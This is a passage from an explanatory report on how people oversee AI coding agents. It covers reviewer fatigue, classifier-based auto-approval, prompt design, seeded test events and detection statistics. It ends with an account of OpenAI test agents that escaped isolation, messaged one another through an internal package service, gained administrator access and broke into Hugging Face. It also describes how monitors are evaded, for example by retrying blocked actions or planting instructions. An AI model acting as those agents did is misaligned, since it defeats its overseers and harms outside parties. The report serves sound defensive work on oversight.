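Turan (2026) turned the argument into a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan labelled 125 actions of a coding agent by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. The last two groups, 83 actions, counted as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and a simulated reviewer saw every action above a threshold, so lowering the threshold increased the share of actions reviewed.

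The reviewer is a formula. With a capacity of *C* reviews, the chance of stopping a dangerous action at review number *ℓ* is:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of stopping one then drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through under full review |
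|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For a capacity of 25, the best policy sends 80 of the 125 actions (64%) to the reviewer. Under full review, *D* is 1, so *r* must be 43%. Under the best policy, *D* × *r* is 58%. The 80 reviews can include at most 80 of the 83 dangerous actions, so *r* is at least 60% under that policy.

No people took part in this simulation. Turan assumed that reviewers make no mistakes when fresh and become less accurate as they tire, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. A separate test used three language-model personas instead of people to measure how much reviewers agree on what is risky. The personas agreed only moderately. The "pragmatic" one called 87 of the actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe.

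The 64% figure is no guide to practice either, because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous. When only 2 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, a decent monitor can send most of those to a person along with a small share of the harmless ones, so the best share of actions to review should be far lower.

Assuming a perfect fresh reviewer also exaggerates how much the share of actions reviewed matters. If every value of *r* were only 17% as high, to match the early catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the best share would still be 64%, because *D* × *r* would shrink by the same factor everywhere. But review would stop about 10% of dangerous actions at that share and 7% under full review, which narrows the gap from 15 percentage points to less than three. A company with reviewers like these would gain more from better prompts or an automatic check than from changing how many actions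 it sends them.

It is more practical to set the number by working back from the time available. If a person can read carefully for four hours a day and each action takes two minutes, they can review 120 actions. The 50 agents make 8,000 calls in an eight-hour day, so each reviewer can cover 1.5% of them. The company should use those reviews for the actions where they would prevent the most expected harm, and rely on other safeguards for the remaining 98.5%. It should also leave some review time unassigned, because an attacker may deliberately overload reviewers to get a harmful action past them.

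### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic and OpenAI both let a model take over most approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic describes it, the process has five steps:

1. When the agent fetches a web page or other outside content, a separate check scans it for planted instructions and attaches a warning if it finds any.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules and the user's narrow permissions let the routine ones through.
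3. The two-stage classifier judges the rest.
4. The agent receives each refusal with a reason, and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without an interface, so that there is nobody to ask, it stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic restored both, the classifier did worse on the company's test of agents overstepping. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

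The classifier also checks tasks that one agent hands to another. Without that check, an instruction the first agent invented would look to the second agent's monitor like a request from the user.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onward, on every plan. A project's own settings file can't switch auto mode on, so a downloaded project can't control how closely its commands are checked.

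In the tests where the classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, it also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic reported in August that after it strengthened the classifier, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The classifier does much worse when it is unclear what the user allowed. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that this external testing found a miss rate of up to 81%, and that 36.8% of actions never reached the classifier. Edits inside the project folder, for example, can bypass it.

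By comparison, the classifier missed 11% of the clearly dangerous commands in the planted-command test. Its accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the command itself is dangerous or the action goes beyond what the user agreed to. Anthropic's first announcement of the feature, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, listed ambiguous intent as one case where a risky action may get through. The person who gave the instruction knows what they meant, so unclear consent is a good reason to ask them, even if a classifier is better at noticing dangerous commands.

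Returning to manual approval gives the user few prompts, and those prompts deserve attention. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 false blocks. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if the errors were independent, but an agent that retries similar commands will probably run into similar errors.

The weakness is that the agent can try again after each block. If an agent tries three versions of a dangerous action, and the classifier has an independent 17% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The instruction not to work around a block should lower that chance, but asking a person after the first block would be safer for the most serious actions.

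OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. Actions inside the sandbox run without approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a feature in which a second agent replaces the person who would review requests to go beyond those limits. The sandbox and its limits stay the same.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At these rates, the 50 agents from the opening example would produce 72 requests an hour under manual approval, but about one every three hours with auto-review.

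In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, the reviewing agent denied 90.3% of actions that went further than the user wanted and 99.3% of those caused by planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers still misled it. They also don't regard it as protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent doesn't check actions.

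### Objections to automatic review

One objection to using a model to check an agent is that the two may share blind spots. If both misread the instruction "clean up old branches" in the same way, the check won't catch the mistake. Companies that use the same classifier would also all repeat its mistakes, whereas tired human reviewers make different mistakes from one another.

Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier removes one source of shared error, and using a different model removes another. In TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, Tony Garcia, the security chief of a financial technology company, describes having one agent write code, another audit it, and a third, built on a different model, search it for vulnerabilities. He gives no figures on how much more this catches. Human reviewers may also miss what a classifier misses. Anthropic's testers caught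 only 5% of the planted commands that the classifier had allowed.

It may be better to have people review the cases where the automatic check lacks evidence. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that can return "unknown" as well as "allowed" or "violation". When they withheld part of the monitor's data and blocked every unknown, one agent completed 77% of harmless tasks, down from 83% with complete data. They suggest sending unknowns to a person instead, with a note of what is missing, but they haven't tested this.

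A second objection is that a company can't hold a classifier accountable, and some decisions legally need a person. Garcia says he has to sign off on audits and spending himself. But a person who approves 97% of prompts, many without reading them, is only formally accountable. It seems fairer to hold someone responsible for the classifier's rules, its thresholds and the decision to use it, since that person has the time and information to make those choices well.

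Accountability also requires knowing that the approver is a person. TechTarget describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent created false online identities and tried to persuade someone to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, but Garcia expects companies will need proof that a human is present for an approval, such as a fingerprint or a hardware key.

The third objection is that automatic review leaves people with little practice. At OpenAI's rates, a developer with one agent making 20 calls an hour would get a request about once every 167 hours of agent work, or roughly once a month. By then, the developer may have lost track of what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying work without AI so they remain able to judge it. That would probably help more than restoring the prompts, because clicking through hundreds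 of harmless requests isn't much practice either. But nobody has shown how much unaided work is enough.

### What a prompt should show

The form of a review determines how much a reviewer can notice. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. The approval request doesn't show that the file contains the rows the user wanted to withhold.

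Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also included the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that an attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

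| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

This direct test of agent oversight suggests that more information helps, but the benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either version.

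Better prompts also take longer to review, so they work best with a selective monitor. In an hour, a reviewer could review about 220 requests with the short description or 108 with the consequence stated. If the queue never runs out and every request is equally likely to be dangerous, the reviewer stops about a fifth more dangerous actions per hour with the short description, because they get through twice as many requests. But if the monitor sends only 100 requests an hour, the reviewer has time to read them all in the longer form and stops 76% of the dangerous ones instead of 45%.

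These rates will probably be worse in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rare. In the study, people with the best prompt rejected 14% of harmless requests. If one request in 100 were unsafe, they would reject about 18 harmless requests for each unsafe one they stopped.

### Reviewing plans in place of steps

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms are moving beyond approval of single actions. People can review a plan before the agent starts, change a proposed action or redirect the agent midway. Amazon's agent service, for instance, can ask a person to confirm an action, or it can hand control back to the person, who can edit the action's details before it runs.

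Reviewing plans makes better use of a reviewer's time than reviewing individual tool calls. If a typical task takes 30 calls, the 50 agents start about 33 tasks an hour. At three minutes per plan, 1.7 reviewers could read every plan, while reading a tenth of the calls would take 3.3 reviewers. Users also seem to engage with plans, since they reject 39% of those that Claude Code presents.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested plan review with 248 participants, who worked with an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. This worked well when the plan was good and the participants stayed involved while the agent carried it out. But they tended to trust plans that were wrong but looked plausible. Plan review also can't catch what goes wrong later. In the invoice example, the planted instruction appeared halfway through, so the plan would have looked fine.

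Checkpoints during a task limit how much work has to be redone after an error. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed in *When Should Users Check?* that people who supervise agents confirm the work so far, locate any error, correct it and have the agent redo the steps that followed. Their model places checkpoints to minimize the expected time for all of this. For example, a hypothetical agent with a 5% chance of an error at each of 30 steps has a 79% chance of making at least one by the end, and an early error could spoil everything after it. With a check every six steps, the agent never has to redo more than six, but the person is interrupted five times.

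In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the study didn't measure how many dangerous actions people stopped. The method assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, so it works better for spreadsheet mistakes than for payments or deletions.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a related form of review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then presents all the changes together. They do not test it on agent oversight.

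### Prompts only for what can't be undone

Garcia's rule is that a person should review the actions the company can't reverse. If 1% of the 1,000 calls an hour are irreversible, one reviewer could spend six minutes on each of those 10 calls.

Products already flag irreversible actions. The case for prompting only on those actions rests on reasoning, and the study of the simulated day gives some reason for caution. One of the seven unrequested actions in that study permanently deleted an old work timesheet. About 35% of the people who had to approve every action allowed it, as did 36% of those who saw only the actions the model selected. So a prompt about an irreversible action still needs to explain why the action might be wrong. Reversibility can also be hard to judge, because a company can restore an edited file but can't recall a secret the agent has already sent out.

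The same study tested rules that people set in advance. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but they blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, a smaller share than either other group. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 at a prompt. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect because the researcher recruited some of this group later instead of assigning everyone at random.

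### Required reasons and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues suggest making people think before they approve. Reviewers could answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" or record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. If a developer wrote "delete local branches only" at the start of a clean-up, a later request to delete shared branches would immediately look wrong.

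Requiring reviewers to give reasons is only a proposal for agent oversight, though research on AI advice offers some support. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that making people think first reduced over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike such systems. Giving reasons would also add 50 minutes of work to 100 requests, at 30 seconds each. People who have to give reasons often will probably start pasting in the same sentence, so a company should ask for them only where a mistake would be serious.

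Rotation, shifts and enforced breaks are also untested on people who oversee agents, although rest breaks helped the volunteers in Mackworth's clock test. In Turan's simulation, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 each could split the 125 actions by rotating and stop every dangerous one, because under its formula a reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews.

If Anthropic's testers are typical, replacing a tired reviewer with a fresh one would raise the catch rate from about 5% to at most 17%. But the new reviewer wouldn't know what the user asked for or what the agent had already done. Rotation should work better when each prompt includes that information, as the fuller prompts in the study by Hossain and colleagues did, and when reviewers change between tasks rather than during one.

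## How to detect that an operator has become desensitised

To show that an operator has become desensitised, a company has to know which alerts were true, see the operator respond to fewer of them over time, and rule out other reasons for the decline. An ordinary log records what the operator clicked and when, but rarely whether the agent's action was harmful.

### What the logs can show

The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect and one of the least informative, because harmful actions are too rare to affect it noticeably. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. The rate could be that high because the system is good or because the officers have stopped questioning it.

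A decline in an operator's objections over time is better evidence of desensitisation than the objection rate itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with an agent less as time passes or as its work becomes more complex. However, people also object less when an agent improves. To find out whether the operator or the agent has changed, a company can give fresh reviewers a mixture of early and late actions without saying which is which. If the reviewers object to both equally often, the change is probably in the operator.

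Response time is an imperfect sign of desensitisation. A developer who has seen the same test command 200 times can recognise it in a second, and a slow answer may only mean that the developer was away. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a test of an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

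Review times can show that an operator approved a request without reading all of it. Most adults read ordinary prose at about four words a second, so an operator who approves a 60-word request after two seconds can't have read it all. A request that stays open for a minute hasn't necessarily been read, because the operator may have been doing something else. Mitchell and colleagues would look for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for review times that don't increase with the complexity of the request. The second pattern is the better warning sign because practice makes all reviews faster, but a long script should still take longer to review than a command that lists files.

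Software can also record whether the operator opens the details of an action, such as the changed lines of code. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. An operator who never opens the details of a deletion either knows the project very well or isn't checking. But opening them proves only that the operator made some effort, as the missed defects in *Looks Fine to Me* showed.

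How often an operator approves an action and later undoes it is a more direct measure of mistaken approvals. But it counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so an operator who also stops checking afterwards will have few reversals. A second reviewer could instead audit a random sample of approvals, but as with suppressed alerts, a sample small enough to review would probably contain no harmful ones.

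*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes adding near-miss reports, the quality of people's overrides, and an analysis of whether reviewers could change the outcome. Operators whose objections never change anything have good reason to stop objecting, even if they have seen few alerts, and the last of these additions helps to rule out that explanation.

### Questionnaires and eye tracking

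Asking operators whether they are tired of alerts is easy and worthwhile, but it can't replace a test of performance. In a preliminary study for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 people accepted plausible results without evaluating them thoroughly and recognised this only in retrospect, so a questionnaire at the time would have missed it.

Operators can also report strain when they are performing well. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 professional airport screeners searched X-ray images for an hour, some with breaks and some without. Those without breaks reported more distress but detected threats just as well. The distress matters for the screeners' own sake and might affect their work over months, but it would have been a mistake to treat it as a sign that they were missing more threats during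 that hour.

Eye tracking measures attention more directly. In the study of security warnings by Vance and colleagues, people looked at fewer points of a warning as the week went on. An operator who never looks at the line with the dangerous command can't have read it, but looking at the line doesn't guarantee understanding it. *Looks Fine to Me* therefore combined gaze and physiological signals with logs, self-reports and a test of whether people found the defect. Physiological signals such as heart rate are even less specific than gaze, since coffee or an approaching deadline can change them.

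These methods also need equipment that few offices have. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on AI oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and notes that studies of how people oversee AI at work are only beginning.

### Why seeded test events give better evidence

A seeded test event is a harmless imitation of a dangerous event, which the company places in the operator's queue to see whether the operator catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these events canaries. The company knows the right answer, decides when the event appears and can give similar events to different people. It can also find out that operators have stopped paying attention before a real disaster happens.

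The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who said in 1964 that it was often suggested for people who watched radar or inspected industrial products. The best-documented use of the idea is threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags.

Threat image projection software at airport checkpoints usually adds a fictional threat to the X-ray images of between 1% and 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added picture. If it wasn't, colleagues search the bag. According to *Threat Image Projection*, a page from the US airport security agency TSA, officers face these tests daily, and the agency uses the results to evaluate individuals and plan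 training.

#### Whether the airport tests measure detection

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million test images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. It compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the fictional threats in the test images also caught more real items. A catch rate one standard deviation higher on the images was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, after adjusting for item type and test difficulty.

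However, the fictional threats were easier to catch than the real items, of which screeners caught 79%. A catch rate of 90% on test images therefore doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real bombs. The rate is more useful for comparing screeners with each other, or the same screener at different times. An earlier study by other researchers found a moderate correlation between this rate and results on covert tests in one set of data and none in another, so the evidence from this airport is encouraging but not conclusive.

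A single screener's score also depends heavily on luck. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. It rises with the number of tests. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

At this airport, an average of 125 test images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9, which is more suitable for decisions about someone's job, would require 500 images, but the average screener saw only 345 in six months.

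The tests became less informative as screeners got better at them. In the first six months, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but four years later it took 189. The average catch rate had risen to around 90%, so screeners' scores differed less. Screeners may have become more skilled, or may have learnt to recognise the pictures. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) had already recommended a large collection of representative threats.

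#### Whether the tests improve detection

The evidence that projection makes screeners better at detecting threats is weaker. The rising catch rate could come from experience, training, hiring or familiarity with the images, and the airport had no comparison group of screeners who weren't shown projected threats.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a good theoretical reason to expect an improvement. In Buser's one-hour experiment, the same screeners caught more threats when half the images contained one than when an eighth did. They also rejected more harmless bags, so most of the gain came from a greater willingness to reject bags. The effect developed as they worked through the images, and telling them how common threats would be wasn't enough to produce it. This suggests that a company can't get the same benefit by warning operators to expect danger.

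### Objections to test events

Test events may look artificial. In one study that Buser and colleagues cite, about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic to screeners. Text is easier to fake than an X-ray image, because an invented shell command can be identical to a real one. Making the command fit the situation is harder, since a request to delete a customer database would stand out in a session about changing a button's colour. Test events for agents should therefore come from real incidents, match the task, and include ordinary commands that the user hasn't agreed to.

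Tests also change what operators expect. Suppose an operator answers 50 prompts a day, one of them a test, and 2 in 10,000 real actions are harmful. The operator will see about 100 tests for every real danger, and may reasonably assume that anything alarming is a test. That assumption does no harm if the right response is the same in both cases and the software reveals the test only after the operator has finished responding. But operators who think a harmful command is a test may reject it without warning anyone, so some tests should continue through escalation.

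Buser and colleagues describe a related danger, in which screeners conclude that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contained no fictional threat. They recommend continuing covert tests as well. For the same reason, an agent system should make the operator judge the real prompt after a test ends, and never approve it automatically.

Operators may dislike their employer testing them in secret. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring oversight is workplace surveillance and that companies could reuse the data to judge performance. They also warn about Goodhart's law, by which people start to work towards a measure once it becomes a target. If a company requires ten seconds of reading time, for example, operators can leave the prompt open that long without reading it.

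The company can reduce distrust by announcing that tests take place, but not when, and by reporting results for teams. Reporting by team also makes statistical sense, because the company will seldom have enough tests to judge an individual fairly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break after one miss does little harm, but retraining would be excessive, because even an operator who catches 90% of dangerous actions misses one in ten.

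The extra work is usually small. Adding 2% to the example monitor's 202 alerts a day means four more alerts, or 12 minutes at three minutes each. The larger problem may be that operators reject more harmless actions, as the screeners did when threats were common. The company also has to make sure that a test command can never run and that nobody later mistakes the test for a real incident in the records.

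### Less able to notice, or less willing to object

If the share of dangerous actions planted as a test that operators catch falls from 17% to 5%, as in the planted-command test that Anthropic reported, the operators may have become worse at recognising danger or just less willing to object. To tell which, the company also needs to know how often they reject harmless actions.

Signal detection theory separately measures how well an operator tells harmful actions from harmless ones (sensitivity) and how dangerous an action must look before the operator rejects it (the criterion). It assumes that the operator forms an impression of how dangerous each action looks. These impressions follow a bell curve around a low average for harmless actions and around a higher average for harmful ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the standard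 definition of sensitivity, written *d′*, as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

Let *H* be the share of harmful actions that the operator catches and *F* the share of harmless ones that the operator rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Then:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

If an operator rejects 3% of harmless actions, the criterion is 1.88 standard deviations above the average harmless action. If the same operator catches 17% of harmful actions, the criterion is 0.95 standard deviations above the average harmful action, so the two averages are 1.88 − 0.95 = 0.93 standard deviations apart. The table compares this starting point with three ways the catch rate could fall to 5%. All the rejection rates for harmless actions are assumptions, because Anthropic didn't publish them for its testers.

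| | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions rejected | Criterion, from the average harmless action | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 1.88 | 0.93 |
| Later, if the operator wants more evidence | 5% | 0.5% | 2.58 | 0.93 |
| Later, if the operator notices less | 5% | 3% | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| Later, if the operator leaves 71% of prompts unread | 5% | 0.9% | 2.37 | 0.73 |

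If rejections of harmless actions fall to 0.5%, sensitivity hasn't changed. The operator has the same limited ability to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones, but now wants more evidence before objecting. More frequent test events with feedback and an easier way to object should help, such as a button the operator can use to ask the agent for an explanation without ending the task.

If operators still reject 3% of harmless actions, they have lost most of their ability to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Urging them to be more suspicious would be a poor remedy, because with a sensitivity of 0.24 they would have to reject about 12% of harmless actions to catch 17% of harmful ones again. They need breaks, fewer prompts, or prompts that make the danger easier to see.

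The calculation can be misleading. The operator in the last row approves most prompts unread and judges the rest as well as ever, but the result looks mainly like a change in criterion. Reading times can reveal the failure to read, since many approvals would come too fast for anyone to have read the prompt.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI assistance usually measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, and so overlook changes in how much evidence people require (their criterion). In Buser's experiment, the screeners' criterion shifted over the hour even though their sensitivity didn't decline. They became less willing to report a threat when threats were rare and more willing when threats were common. If agent operators behave the same way, their criterion deserves at least as much attention as fatigue.

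The formula assumes that harmful and harmless actions vary equally in how dangerous they look. Buser found that this was wrong for baggage, where images with threats varied about one and a half times as much as those without. If the same were true of agents' actions, a change in criterion that cut rejections of harmless actions from 3% to 0.5% would lower the share of harmful actions caught only to about 8%, so a fall to 5% would also involve some loss of sensitivity. No published figure exists for agents, but a company could estimate the ratio as Buser did, by making test events more common in some periods and comparing how often operators reject harmful and harmless actions in each.

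### How many test events it takes

A fall in catches can also be chance. For a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the approximate number of events needed in each period is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the catch rates before and after. For a fall from 17% to 5%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.141 + 0.048) / 0.0144, or about 103. A slightly more exact version gives about 105.

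At one test event a day, each period would last 105 working days, or about five months, so detecting the change would take ten months. By then the operator would have been desensitised for a long time, and the company would probably have replaced the agent. Detecting a smaller fall, from 17% to 12%, would take about 780 events, or more than three years of work, in each period. Five tests a day would shorten each 105-day period to 21 days, but a tenth of the operator's 50 daily prompts would then be fake, and the job would no longer resemble ordinary work.

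Rejections of harmless actions are much easier to measure, because nearly every real prompt is harmless. About 430 prompts in each period, or nine days' work at 50 prompts a day, are enough to detect a fall in the rejection rate from 3% to 0.5%. However, the company has to record why people reject actions, because a developer may reject a safe command for being the wrong approach. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate for their airport because screeners had rejected many bags for reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid.

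Pooling results across operators makes the test practical, because twenty operators with one event each per day produce 105 events in just over five days. But a pooled catch rate can hide which operators got worse. Suppose 20 of 100 operators catch 85% of dangerous actions and the other 80 catch none, for a pooled rate of 17%. If 14 of the 20 careful operators stop reading, the pooled rate falls to 5%. It would also fall to 5% if all 100 operators had been catching 17% and each dropped to 5%. In the first case, the company should talk to the 14 operators and find out why the other 80 never caught anything. In the second, it should change the prompts or the workload for everyone.

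Buser studied screeners at an airport for four months and also found large differences between people, which accounted for 9.9% of the variation in whether screeners caught a projected threat. Time on the task, workload, time of day and day of the study together accounted for 1.8%. A company should therefore compare each operator with their own earlier results and then average the changes. It also needs more than 105 events if a few operators supply most of them, because repeated results from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

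### Separating exposure from other changes

Even a reliable fall in catches is evidence of desensitisation only once the company has ruled out other causes. People see late prompts later in the day, when they are tired for other reasons. Those prompts may also come from harder parts of a task, or the company may have updated the agent.

In the four-month airport study, Buser modelled several of these factors together. The analysis covered 1,170 sessions, in which screeners worked in a quiet room for up to an hour. The catch rate fell during a session only when screeners had to inspect many images per minute. Analysing time alone would not have shown this. However, screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the later images came from people who felt able to continue. Adjusting for time of day can't remove this selection effect.

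An experiment can detect desensitisation better by directly varying how many prompts an operator answers before a test event. The operator answers 100 on randomly chosen days and only 20 on the others, when a classifier handles most routine actions. The test comes at the same time every day, and each operator works under both conditions, so neither the time of day nor differences between people can explain the result.

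To control for difficulty, the company should have fresh reviewers rate the test events beforehand, then randomly assign events of similar difficulty to both kinds of day. It should use the same version of the agent throughout or, if it can't, the same mix of versions on both kinds of day. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the operator tires. Such a change could make the operator seem to be failing when the agent has made its requests harder to question.

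With 20 operators each tested once a day, the company would collect 105 events for each kind of day in about 11 working days. But tests would make up about 5% of prompts on quiet days and 1% on busy ones, so the tests' rarity on busy days could by itself produce a difference. To keep the share equal, the company could test each operator on only one quiet day in five and schedule five times as many quiet days. The experiment would then take a little over six weeks.

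This design measures the effect of a day's prompts. An operator who became desensitised over the previous year might do equally badly on both kinds of day. To measure this slower effect, a company could follow new operators from their first week and randomly assign some of them to start answering prompts later. After three months, it would give the same test events to operators who had been answering prompts and to those who had just begun. The late starters should have done similar work in the meantime, or the comparison would mix the effect of the prompts with that of job experience.

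### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to interrupt and override them. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must also be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its output and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it. The duty isn't in force yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can run commands, so Article 14 won't cover most of the agents discussed here.

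Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require companies to test their overseers. A provider can design a clear display and a working stop button, and warn users about over-reliance, without finding out whether anyone notices a dangerous action.

The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on a system's decisions, whether they have time to intervene, and whether the interface risks alert fatigue. It also suggests simulating anomalies during work, using methods such as threat image projection. The EDPS states that its briefing offers no legal interpretation. In finance, The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by a software executive, argues that banks need evidence of where human checks catch real problems. It concedes that no single formula exists for assessing these checks.

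No standard appears to require companies to measure the performance of people who oversee AI agents. The European Union already requires extra training for baggage screeners who catch too small a share of the fake threats projected into their X-ray images.

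## Alerts that were seen and not acted on: OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen three warnings in the seven weeks before the break-in, but the tests continued. OpenAI's own account fits other explanations better than it fits alert fatigue.

### The sequence of warnings

Most of the agents involved were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they reached the internet and left one another messages on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Agents in earlier training runs had done the same. The table is based on OpenAI's August technical report.

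| Date | Warning or event | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the collapse of Artifactory under the agents' activity | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, took the service offline and closed the routes they knew of |
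| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI describes no alert |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That description fits the outcome, but staff did investigate the 27 June alert and took Artifactory offline on 5 July. Taking it offline was only a partial fix, because agents had internet access again just after midnight on 8 July.

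More attentive staff could have stopped the tests in June or early July, but they had no alert about the break-in itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

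### Were the responders desensitised?

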